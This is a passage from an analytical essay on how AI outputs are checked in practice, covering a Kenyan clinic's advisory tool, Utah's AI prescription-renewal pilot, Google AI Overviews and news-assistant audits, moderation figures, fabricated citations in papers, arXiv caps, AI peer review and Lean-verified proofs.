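During the first Penda study, AI Consult also ran silently for the officers without access, so that researchers could see which warnings it would have given. One of these officers' patients, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate, died. The tool had produced several red warnings recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the officer couldn't see them. Korom and colleagues concluded that the warnings might have prevented the lapse in care if the officer had seen and followed them.

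Access to the tool didn't guarantee safety either. An infant in the AI group died after the tool had recommended oxygen, and nobody knows whether the officer saw the warning. But an officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her spot a child's heart problem she would otherwise have missed. A specialist later confirmed the diagnosis.

The later trial allows a rough estimate of the harm that delay might cause. Its best estimate was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Across Penda's 400,000 visits a year, that would mean 2,000 fewer failures, with a range from 5,200 fewer to 400 more. The AI model cost about four cents per patient. If these estimates are right, a clinic network that waits for a trial of 100,000 patients will probably harm more people by waiting than by starting now.

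This argument depends on Penda's circumstances. Its officers had little access to senior doctors, the tool only advised them, and earlier testing had found few dangerous suggestions. A hospital considering an untested model to decide who gets intensive care has much less reason to hurry. Penda also shows that a tool can be deployed and tested at the same time, because it gave the tool to half its officers and compared them with the rest.

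### Utah's first 250 renewals

A staged release also gathers evidence during use, but starts with full human review and gradually removes that review. In January 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions. State and federal laws don't allow AI to do this, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA signalled that it wouldn't intervene.

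The system renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. It checks for warning signs and drug interactions, then decides whether a renewal seems appropriate, and passes uncertain cases to a clinician. Medical Economics (2026) reports that a physician must approve the first 250 renewals in each drug class before they go to the pharmacy, after which the AI can act alone in that class. Reviewers then check about 10% of renewals, and later only occasional random ones, according to HLTH (2026).

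Progress has been slower than the plan might suggest. About three months after launch, the state reported no serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence of benefit (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*). In July, physicians were still reviewing every renewal, although the company expected to automate renewals fully soon (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). That month, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the state's medical board wanted the pilot stopped. By October, Utah's programme had expanded to pilots with three more companies (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

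Outside reviewers have already found risks that the checks before launch missed. The company and several Utah-licensed clinicians had reviewed the drug list, but members of the state's medicine and pharmacy boards later raised concerns about some of the drugs still on it. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, and adding questions about bleeding before any renewal of certain blood thinners.

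The memorandum also makes a reasonable case for the pilot. Pharmacists in most states can already issue some refills from dispensing records alone, and busy clinics often approve renewals with little individual review. The memorandum cites an estimate that links missed medication to about 125,000 US deaths a year. Easier renewals might prevent some of those deaths, but people also stop taking drugs because of side effects, cost or forgetfulness, so the number prevented could be small.

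If physicians find no errors in 250 renewals, the 3/n rule puts the error rate below 1.2% with 95% confidence. A single error would raise that limit to about 1.9%. Checking 250 renewals can therefore rule out frequent errors, but not rare dangerous ones. If one renewal in 1,000 were dangerous, physicians would have a 78% chance of seeing none in the first 250. At that rate, 100,000 automatic renewals would include about 100 dangerous ones.

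*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes the 250 as the first 250 patients, not 250 renewals per drug class. Spread across 192 drugs, that would be little more than one case per drug. The later 10% sample would add evidence as volume grew. After 10,000 renewals, physicians would have checked about 1,000, and finding no errors would put the error rate below 0.3%. The other 9,000 would have gone to pharmacies without a physician's review.

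Even a very large sample can't reveal errors that the reviewing physicians can't detect. A pharmacy record shows which drugs a patient has collected, but it may not show that a recent blood test found failing kidneys or that another doctor stopped the drug last week. If the AI and the physician both rely on that record, they may agree on every renewal and make the same mistakes. The state's memorandum recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full medical records or have a free video appointment, but patients could decline both.

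## News summaries, search answers and content moderation

Google tests in advance the AI system that writes summaries above its search results, but nobody reads a particular summary before the person who searched, so only that person is in a position to check it. By contrast, when an AI system renews a prescription in Utah, a pharmacist still dispenses the drug.

### How a search answer is put together

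Google calls these summaries AI Overviews. As Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) explain in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Google's software first estimates whether a summary would add to the ordinary results and be of good quality. If so, the software finds relevant web pages, and a version of Google's Gemini model writes a short answer from them, with links to the pages that are supposed to support it.

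Google can withhold AI summaries on topics where mistakes are likely, which is a kind of check. In March and April 2026, Xu and co-authors ran 55,393 trending US searches and got an AI Overview for 13.7% of them. The share was 7.5% for politics, and Google turns the feature off for some breaking news, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Google is less cautious about health, as Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) found in *Does the Citation Matter?* when they put 3,611 health questions to it in September and got an AI Overview for 96.4%.

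The links are meant to let readers check the answer, but a correct answer can have links that don't support it. The model can state something it learned in training and attach a page on the same subject that never mentions it. Agnoli and colleagues also suggest that the system may write an answer first and look for matching pages afterwards. They can't tell which explanation is right, but AI Overviews without sources scored about as well against doctors' marking criteria as those with sources (40% and 39% of the available points), which suggests that the links often contribute little to the answer.

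An answer can also be false even when its source supports it. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post claiming he had won a hot-dog-eating championship that he had made up. A day later, Google listed him first among hot-dog-eating tech journalists and cited the fictional contest.

### More right answers, fewer supported ones

Oumi, an AI start-up, tested both accuracy and support for *The New York Times*, whose article also appeared as the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*. It ran 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. Among the correct answers, however, the share whose links didn't fully support them rose from 37% to 56%. Multiplying these figures gives the share of all answers in each group:

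| | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and the links fully support it | 54% | 40% |
| Right, but the links don't fully support it | 31% | 51% |
| Wrong | 15% | 9% |

The answers were more accurate in February, but a reader who believed only what the links confirmed would have had to reject more of them.

Google told the *Times* that the study had "serious holes". Oumi took its questions from SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark that Google says contains wrong answers and doesn't resemble what people search for. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* adds that SimpleQA consists of questions that at least one AI model had failed, and that OpenAI designed it for models without web access. Mistakes in the answer key can't easily explain the improvement between rounds, since both rounds used the same benchmark. But Google is right that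 the 9% error rate may not apply to ordinary searches.

The figures for unsupported answers also depend on Oumi's own AI checker, HallOumi, which seems to be too strict. When Agnoli and colleagues compared it with human coders on 100 statements, the coders found 67% supported and HallOumi only 54%. The 56% figure is therefore probably too high. The increase from 37% is harder to dismiss, unless HallOumi is more likely to reject the way Gemini 3 words its answers.

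Results from other audits vary widely on how often the links support the text. After correcting for HallOumi's strictness, Agnoli and colleagues estimate that the sources supported 57% of the cited statements in health answers (95% confidence interval 45% to 69%). One unsupported statement was advice to a parent to keep a child awake after a bump to the head, which appeared on none of the cited pages. Xu and colleagues found support for 89% of 98,020 claims across all topics, and for 95% of the health claims.

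Much of that gap probably comes from differences in method. Xu's team accepted support from any page cited anywhere in the summary, even if the page was less specific than the claim, and used a different AI checker. Their health searches were trending terms that produced only 74 summaries, while Agnoli's questions were long and often complicated. Xu's team found that 11% of claims were unsupported, but some summaries cited social media posts that the researchers couldn't read. If those posts supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that cited them, the figure would fall to about 5%. Still, 2.7% of all claims contradicted a page that the same summary cited, and only 42% of summaries had support for every claim.

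Agnoli and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to grade the accuracy of the health answers against criteria that doctors had written. For 2,065 questions, the doctors had listed at least one inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the answers to those questions made such a claim. For questions about emergencies, 94.9% of answers directed people to care with appropriate urgency. Answers lost points for accuracy mostly because of missing content, which a reader without medical training would struggle to notice. The study didn't grade ordinary search results in the same way, so it can't show whether people would have learned more from them.

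### Tens of millions of wrong answers an hour?

The much-repeated claim that AI Overviews give tens of millions of wrong answers every hour comes from the *Times* article, which combined Oumi's error rate with the more than 5 trillion searches Google handles each year.

The multiplication is right. Five trillion searches a year is 571 million an hour, and 9% of that is 51 million. But this assumes that every search produces an AI Overview. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) examined the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that only 18% of their searches produced one. At that share, the number of wrong answers falls to about 9 million an hour, and at Xu's 13.7% it falls to 7 million. AI Overviews would have to appear on 39% of searches for the number to reach even 20 million.

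Pew's figure comes from real searches but is old, and the feature may have spread since then. Xu's is more recent but comes from trending searches, half of them about sports. AI Overviews also appear much more often when people phrase a search as a question (64.7% of the time in Xu's data), which is when they are most likely to want an answer rather than a website.

The calculation also assumes that typical searches are as hard as SimpleQA questions. With Xu's share, a real error rate of 2% would mean about 1.6 million wrong answers an hour. But SimpleQA tests one fact per question, while the summaries in Xu's study contained about 13 claims each. If each claim independently had a 1% chance of being false, 12% of summaries would contain at least one false claim. A few million wrong answers shown per hour is a more defensible guess than tens of millions, but it is still a guess, and it doesn't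 measure how many people believed them.

### News questions, marked by journalists

The largest test of AI answers about news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published with the BBC in October 2025. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave in May and June 2025. The main results come from 2,709 answers to 30 questions that every broadcaster used, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?"

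The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of these answers. Serious sourcing faults affected 31%, major inaccuracies 20%, and a serious lack of context 14%. Outdated facts were common. In late May, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope in at least one answer, although he had died in April. Copilot included the date of his death in the same answer.

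The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), overstates these results. An answer that gave no source could count as having a significant problem even if everything in it was true. Gemini had serious sourcing faults in 72% of its answers, compared with 15% to 24% for the other three assistants. Without Gemini, the overall share of answers with a significant problem would have been about 34% instead of 45%. The 20% figure for accuracy is more useful to a reader who mainly wants to know whether the facts are right, and it hardly varied between assistants (18% to 22%).

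Public broadcasters compete with AI companies for audiences and want more control over how those companies use their work, so they have an interest in bad results. The journalists also knew they were marking AI answers and didn't mark any human-written summaries for comparison. But they published many of the errors, and recognizing an error such as naming a dead pope as the current one doesn't depend much on the marker's standards.

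The BBC had done an earlier round in December 2024, which allows a rough comparison. In the BBC's results, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, even though the first round used paid versions of three of the assistants and the second used free ones. With 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, that drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but the fall in major inaccuracies from 31% to 25% could be. The assistants refused 3% of questions in the first BBC round and 0.5% in the international study, so readers now have to check some answers that they wouldn't have received before.

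The EBU hoped to continue the research on a rolling basis. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026) still cited the 2025 results, so a second international round had probably not appeared by then. The models in the study, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are now well out of date.

More recent tests are smaller and have more encouraging results. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. According to Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, many of the answers to its first 22 questions were reliable, and none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive ones. Some answers still presented old information as current, or gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

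In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that every chatbot caught that falsehood. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots were better overall than the search engines at challenging false claims, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. This is one of the few tests that compare AI with a realistic alternative, and people who relied on a chatbot in it would have been better informed. Thirty questions about propaganda can't show whether the same is true of everyday news.

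### Do readers open the links?

Google users rarely click the links in AI summaries. In Pew's data, they did so on 1% of visits to pages that had a summary. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They were also more likely to stop browsing altogether after visiting a page with a summary (26% compared with 16%).

Searches that produce a summary may differ from those that don't, so those comparisons don't prove that summaries discourage clicking. Agarwal and Sen's two-week randomised experiment with 1,000 users is better evidence. Xu and colleagues report that AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38% in that experiment, without making users more satisfied.

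Readers can catch some wrong answers without opening a cited link, because they sometimes know enough to spot a mistake or can see one on the page. When Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, he was told there were "no credible reports" of his death. He could see that something was wrong without clicking anything, because a newspaper headline just below was about the mystery surrounding the death. If opening a link were the only way to check an answer, coverage would be about 1%, and at least 99% of wrong answers would get past the reader. That estimate is too pessimistic, given these other ways to check and the fact that many searches are trivial.

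People report checking far more often than Pew's data suggest. Among people who use chatbots for news, 42% say they always or often click through to the sources, according to an account of the 2026 Reuters Institute survey by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. The survey's figure for all respondents is 4%, because only about 9% use chatbots for news. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) gives a figure of one in four for ChatGPT users. People who use chatbots for news are probably more curious than the average Google user, and people tend to overstate habits that make them look careful. But the Reuters Institute survey did find that chatbot users were more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they clicked to verify something.

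Poor links make answers hard to check, even for careful readers. In Oumi's February test, a reader who rejected every answer that its links didn't fully support would have rejected 56% of the correct ones. After enough of these false alarms, a reader could reasonably stop opening links.

A reader who catches an error also protects only themselves, whereas a clerk who finds a fake case in a brief protects everyone who relies on the court's decision. After one reader spots a mistake in a search answer, the next person to ask may still see it, or a different one, because Google can generate a new answer each time.

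### Ten books that didn't exist

At least one editor normally checks a newspaper article for mistakes before publication. In May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer supplement that recommended 15 books. Ten of them didn't exist, although the list credited them to real novelists, including Isabel Allende and Andy Weir.

The freelance writer who compiled the list had used AI and later admitted he hadn't checked the result. King Features, which produced the supplement and sold it to newspapers, didn't catch the errors either. The *Sun-Times* newsroom didn't review the supplement before it was printed, because the paper had bought it from outside. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* ran it too. Readers discovered the problem within days.

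Any of these people could have looked up the 15 titles in a few minutes, so lack of time probably doesn't explain the failure. It seems more likely that each organisation assumed someone earlier had checked them. The law firm in the *Leiske* case had a similar problem, although a partner there had assigned the checking to someone.

One case can't show how often newspapers print unchecked AI copy. This one became famous partly because a made-up book credited to a well-known author is easy to catch by looking it up, as is a false reference in a research paper.

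### What moderation figures leave out

Social media platforms use software to remove posts because there are too many for people to read. The AI output here is a decision to remove a post or leave it up. The software can remove posts that the rules allow or leave up posts that they forbid. The user whose post was removed is often the first person to look closely at the decision.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain a removal and let the person who posted the content appeal, and they can't leave the appeal to software alone. Platforms must also publish regular reports with indicators of their automated systems' accuracy and possible error rate, the number of complaints, and the number of decisions they reversed. The largest platforms have to break the accuracy figures down by official EU language, which matters because a good average can hide poor results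 in a language with few speakers.

These figures are easy to misread. Suppose software screens a million posts, of which 10,000 break the rules. It removes 8,000 of those and, by mistake, 990 permitted posts. It is right about 99.7% of the posts, but software that removed nothing would be right about 99%. Of the posts it removed, 11% should have stayed up.

If a tenth of the people who wrongly lost a post appeal, along with 1% of those who broke the rules, the platform receives 179 appeals. If staff then restore 90 of the permitted posts and no others, the platform can report that it reversed 50% of appealed removals, or 1% of all removals. A critic would quote the first figure and the platform the second, but neither is close to the 11% of removals that were mistakes.

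The reversals don't include the other 900 wrongful removals, because the users didn't appeal or lost their appeals. They also don't include the 2,000 forbidden posts that the software missed. People can complain if a platform rejects their report of a post, but this doesn't cover posts that nobody reported. As with the count of court decisions on fake citations, a rise in reversals doesn't necessarily mean that errors have become more common.

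A platform could get better figures by having people review random samples of its decisions. In this example, a sample of 1,000 removed posts would include about 110 mistakes, but a sample of 1,000 posts left up would include only about two, too few for a useful estimate.

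## Scientific papers and peer review

Readers of the *Chicago Sun-Times* noticed within days that ten books it had listed were invented. Invented references in scientific papers usually go undetected for much longer, although several groups are supposed to check a paper before and after publication.

Authors are the first to check a paper, and they are responsible for everything in it. Many then post it on a preprint server, a website for papers that haven't been through peer review. Moderators there screen out work that isn't serious research, but they don't verify results. When the authors submit the paper to a journal, an editor decides whether to send it to a few experts, most of them unpaid, for review. After publication, readers may notice mistakes, and the journal can correct or retract the paper.

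Reviewers have to ration their time. Ma notes that they can often form a first opinion of whether a result is new or important from the abstract, a figure and their knowledge of the field. To judge whether the claims are sound, they have to follow the whole argument. Looking up references is a low priority. A typical biomedical paper has about 50 of them, so confirming that they all exist would take most of an hour at a minute each.

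### An audit of 97 million references

In *Fabricated citations*, a letter published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and their co-authors measured how many invented references end up in published papers. They scanned 2,471,758 papers that appeared in the open-access part of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical research, between January 2023 and mid-February 2026.

About 77% of the references, or 97.1 million, had a PubMed identifier, a number unique to one paper. A program looked up each number and compared that paper's details with the reference. Filters and an AI model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, then excluded mismatches caused by formatting problems or shortened titles. The program searched for the remaining titles in four large databases, including Google Scholar, and counted a reference as fabricated only if none of them had it.

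One study found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and then to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

That averages only about four fabricated references per 100,000 over the whole period, but the rate has risen recently. By early 2026 it was about 14 per 100,000, assuming papers had as many references then as before.

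The rate per paper matters more to people who combine many studies. Someone who reviewed 300 papers from early 2026 would have about a two-in-three chance of including at least one with an invented reference, if such papers were spread evenly. Review articles, which often inform clinical guidelines, contained invented references 57% more often than other papers, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026).

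Most affected papers (2,564 of 2,810) had only one or two invented references. In one of the worst cases, a 2025 paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references checked didn't exist, though all 18 fitted the narrow topic and named real urologists. An invented reference means that no author, editor or reviewer looked it up and acted on the result, though it doesn't prove that the paper's own results are wrong.

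The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit, which means they had acted on about 45. "Most people assume someone is checking", Maxim Topaz told ThePrint. Publishers have a partial excuse, since many of the papers were only months old and perhaps nobody had told them about the problem.

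### What the audit can't see

Three reviewers checked 500 of the program's results without knowing its verdicts and found that it was right 91% of the time when it called a reference fabricated. About 360 of the 4,046 references it flagged are therefore probably false alarms. The researchers didn't estimate how many fabricated references the program missed.

The audit may have missed many invented papers. An invented paper has no PubMed identifier of its own, so the audit could detect one only if the reference gave a wrong identifier. Topaz and colleagues describe the 23% of references they excluded as mainly websites, books and similar sources, but any invented paper cited without an identifier would also have been excluded.

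In a second audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for the titles of 111 million references from three preprint servers and a sample of PubMed Central, whether or not the references had an identifier. Some real references fail to match because of formatting or gaps in the databases, so the researchers used the failure rate from before language models were widely used as a baseline and counted only the excess as invented. By August 2025, the excess in PubMed Central was 0.27% of references, about 20 times the *Lancet* audit's rate for the end of 2025.

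Zhao's method could also overcount, because the excess would include any increase in citations of real sources that databases don't cover. The true rate probably lies between the two estimates, which are far apart. Zhao and colleagues put the excess at 0.39% on arXiv, the largest preprint server, and 1.91% on SSRN, a server for the social sciences and law. Both rates are higher than the 0.14% that İlter found in AI survey papers after correcting the mistaken 17%. If the trends up to August continued, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

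Neither audit checked whether the real papers cited support the claims attached to them. Jung, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Citation integrity in the AI era*, warn that citing a real paper for a claim it doesn't support can distort estimates of risk and clinical recommendations, just as a fabricated citation can. People make citation errors too. Topaz and colleagues cite systematic reviews that found errors of some kind in about one in four references in medical journals. Many are presumably harmless slips, but their frequency suggests that reviewers don't normally check references, whoever wrote them.

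### Did AI cause the rise?

The *Lancet* audit couldn't determine the cause, as *Practical Neurology* notes, and its evidence on this point is mostly timing. Language models became widely available in late 2022 and 2023, papers take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, and the sharp rise began in mid-2024. These dates fit only loosely. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so the first affected papers would have been published in the first half of 2023. Researchers may have needed another year to adopt the tools. Zhao and colleagues suggest instead that the rise began only after the arrival of AI search and research assistants, which produce citations automatically.

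Other explanations are possible. Paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts, may have become more active, and PubMed Central may have changed which journals it includes. Topaz and colleagues found signs of a mill, with the same two authors on 11 papers in one surgical journal, but those papers account for only 15 of the 4,046 references.

Zhao's team has better evidence. They estimated language model use from the wording of arXiv abstracts and found more invented references in subfields with more AI use (a correlation of 0.44) and in individual papers with more signs of AI. On arXiv, the share of papers with a few unmatched references (up to 10% of the list) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. This looks more like many authors accepting a few bad suggestions than a small number of mills producing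 worthless papers.

AI is very probably the main cause of these nonexistent references, although its exact share is unknown. The evidence is a correlation, and careless authors may be more likely both to use AI and to make mistakes without it. But careless authors working by hand tend to copy real references wrongly, whereas language models are known to invent plausible papers that don't exist.

The authors who cited invented work also tended to be inexperienced. On arXiv, the last author on these papers, often the senior member of the team, had published 62% fewer earlier papers than last authors on comparable papers. By 2025 these authors, the least able to recognise a fake reference in their field, had caught up and were writing about as much as everyone else.

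### Two papers a month

The growing volume of papers reaches preprint servers before journals. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions roughly doubled over eight years, then roughly doubled again in two. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for arXiv's staff and volunteer moderators.

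Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says that a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time (Gault, 2026). This can delay other people's papers by days or weeks. arXiv had already tried narrower measures. In late 2025 it stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers unless they had passed peer review. In January it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author, and in May it announced one-year bans for people who submit unchecked AI text.

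From 1 October 2026, arXiv limits each person to two submissions a month and three papers under consideration at once. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools.

Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions still rose, to a record 42,152 in October. That was 4.4% more than in September, but only about 1% more per day, because October is a day longer. Over the previous two years, submissions had grown by an average of 2.8% a month. The cap may have slowed growth a little, or October may have been an ordinary month. Submissions can also keep growing under the cap, because most researchers presumably never submitted more than two papers a month. The cap applies only to the person who submits, so telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects large collaborations to get around it by having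 different members submit.

Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties the pace of science to the hours moderators have available, when a researcher with AI tools can now get from a question to a result in days. Rejected papers also count towards the limit. This is a fair complaint for an honest and very productive researcher. Without some limit, though, the volunteer moderators would have half as much time per paper as two years ago, unless arXiv recruited more volunteers or automated more of the screening.

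arXiv's moderators stop some invented references, even though checking references isn't their job. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv had rejected and found that invented references were several times as common in them as in accepted ones. But they estimate that 78.8% of invented references still got through. Journals seem to have stopped an even smaller share. When the researchers traced 2,241 preprints from the biology server bioRxiv to their published versions, 85.3% of the invented references remained.

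Journals could fix much of this without asking more of reviewers. If a research team can check 97 million references automatically, a journal can check 50 before it sends a paper to reviewers, and ask the authors about any it can't find, as Topaz and colleagues recommend. Authors who rely on AI would probably then run the same check before submitting, so the remaining errors would mainly be real papers cited for claims they don't support.

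### When reviewers use AI too

AI researchers adopted the tools early, and their own conferences are under some strain. Submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in the two years before the cap. As mentioned earlier, about one in twenty papers accepted by two leading computer science conferences in 2025 had at least two references that were probably invented. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 100 invented references in 53 papers from NeurIPS, one of the two conferences. Two-thirds were entirely made up, and all 100 had several details wrong, so looking up almost any part of the reference would have exposed it.

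AI also writes some of the reviews. Ma cites a report in *Nature* that AI had generated 21% of the reviews for a major AI conference. Software that detects AI text makes mistakes, so the real share may differ. If every paper has three reviewers and each reviewer has a 21% chance of submitting an AI-generated review, about half of the papers will get at least one, though the conference's records will still show three reviews for each.

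Ma worries about a loop in which AI systems review papers that AI systems wrote. An AI-generated manuscript has already scored above the average acceptance threshold for a workshop at ICLR, another large AI conference, though workshops are easier to get into than the main programme. How well AI finds mistakes in papers determines whether its reviews are worse than those tired volunteers would have written.

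### A hundred planted errors

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers, some by altering the text and some by deleting important information. General AI models and two commercial review tools then reviewed the papers, and another AI model judged which planted errors they had found.

| System | Planted errors found, of 100 | Comments on the ten papers | Cost per paper |
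|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | $0.18 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | about $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with thinking | 52 | 227 | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | $0.03 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | subscription |

These runs date from March to June 2026, and differences of a few errors between systems could be due to chance. Litvak cites an error-injection study across eight fields in which the best result was similar, at 71.6%.

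Different systems found different errors, and together they caught 93 of the 100. Running the same model three times added nothing. This is more encouraging than the tests of AI judges described earlier, where extra models barely helped. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. For example, Litvak had deleted one paper's statement that it reported all measures and exclusions. A careful reviewer would ask about the missing statement, because researchers who report only the measures that worked can make a chance result look real.

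Combining systems also produces many more comments to read. The 11 systems on Litvak's full list made 3,641 comments, or about 364 per paper, many of them presumably duplicates. Nobody checked how many of those comments were right. GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments per paper, of which roughly seven matched planted errors. The rest could describe real flaws in the original papers or be false alarms.

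In another study, *To Err Is Human* (2025), people did check all 316 mistakes that an AI checker had flagged in 60 published AI papers. They confirmed 263 (83.2%) and considered 86 of those substantive. An editor using this checker would get about five flags per paper, of which one or two would matter, and that seems well worth the time. Because the papers were already published, the confirmed mistakes had got past their authors and whoever reviewed them. The checker also caught 60% of 90 planted mistakes. Neither study tested human reviewers on the same planted mistakes, so they can't show whether AI catches more or fewer than people do.

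*The Verification Bottleneck* puts the share of manuscript errors that AI catches at 21%. Later tests have found higher rates, although planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. The models found nearly all the errors in Litvak's first set, so he had to make them subtler. The resulting percentages depend partly on how hard he made the errors to find.

Journals are starting to use these tools anyway. The American Economic Association and the Econometric Society have agreed to add assessments by Refine.ink to their journals' submission process. In Litvak's test, Refine.ink found the largest number of errors that no other system found, but it was among the weakest on causal inference, which is central to much of modern economics. It may have improved since June. It will probably help as an addition to human review, provided that editors don't use fewer human reviewers when it finds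 no problems.

### Proofs a machine can check

Mathematicians have a much stronger check. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a person or an AI system writes out the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof, including steps that an ordinary proof might leave out as obvious. A small core program then tests whether each step follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms and from results it has already accepted. It rejects the proof if any step fails, however convincing the rest is.

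On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns polytopes, flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. A polytope's diameter is the largest number of edges needed to travel along edges from one corner to another. Hirsch's original conjecture was that the diameter is never more than the number of sides minus the number of dimensions. A cube has six sides and three dimensions, so its limit is three, which is also its diameter. Francisco Santos disproved the original conjecture in 2010 with a polytope that exceeds the limit by about 5%.

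The polynomial version made the weaker claim that some fixed polynomial in those two numbers always limits the diameter. In 2010, Gil Kalai ran an online collaboration that tried and failed to settle it, as he recalls in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (Kalai, 2026). OpenAI's proof constructs polytopes whose diameter grows faster than any polynomial. The result matters for the simplex method, a standard way to solve optimisation problems, because its textbook form moves along edges from corner to corner.

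Nobody could check this proof by building an example, because even the smallest polytope in it has too many dimensions. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts puts the number at 10 to the power of 10¹⁹, a figure she got from an AI system. She works on the simplex method, but hadn't read the proof when she wrote that she believed the result because it had a Lean certificate. That seems reasonable, because Lean checks every step and catches close to 100% of logical gaps. In its report on another OpenAI proof, about the equations of fluid flow, Scientific American writes that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness".

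Some AI results in mathematics are easy to check without Lean. The Jacobian conjecture says that a certain kind of function built from polynomials can always be reversed. Monash Lens' *hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx* explains that a counterexample in three dimensions fit in one social media post, and other mathematicians could confirm it with a direct calculation.

### What Lean leaves to people

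Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement is the one people meant. Suppose someone formalised the Hirsch conjecture with a definition of a polytope that also allowed shapes stretching to infinity. A disproof could then be valid but not apply to ordinary, bounded polytopes. A mathematician who knows the field therefore has to read the definitions and the final theorem, and check that the proof doesn't rely on extra assumptions. This is usually far less work than reading the proof, and the amount of work doesn't depend on the proof's length.

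A certificate also doesn't show why a result is true. Kalai reports that the mathematician Jesús De Loera is planning an online seminar to study the new results on optimisation, so for now experts may accept some theorems that few or none of them understand. They can come to understand a proof later. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, describes an earlier OpenAI proof, also checked in Lean, that five colours aren't enough to colour the plane so that points exactly one unit apart always have different colours. The AI showed that any such five-colouring would imply one of a better-behaved kind, and then that no colouring of that kind exists. Gasarch had assumed that it had simply searched for a bigger example than anyone had found before, but he was able to explain the actual idea in a few lines.

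Most of science has no equivalent of Lean, because a drug's effectiveness can't be proved from axioms. But mathematicians who formalise a long proof often start with a "blueprint" that breaks it into small claims, so that different people can check different parts, and Ma proposes that researchers in other fields publish a similar map with each paper, showing which evidence and assumptions each claim depends on. Authors would do this work once, so that every reader wouldn't have to reconstruct the argument. The proposal is only a prototype so far, and an author could use AI to fill in the map as carelessly as to write the paper. Even with an accurate map, a reviewer would still have to judge whether the experiment behind a claim was sound.

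## Software

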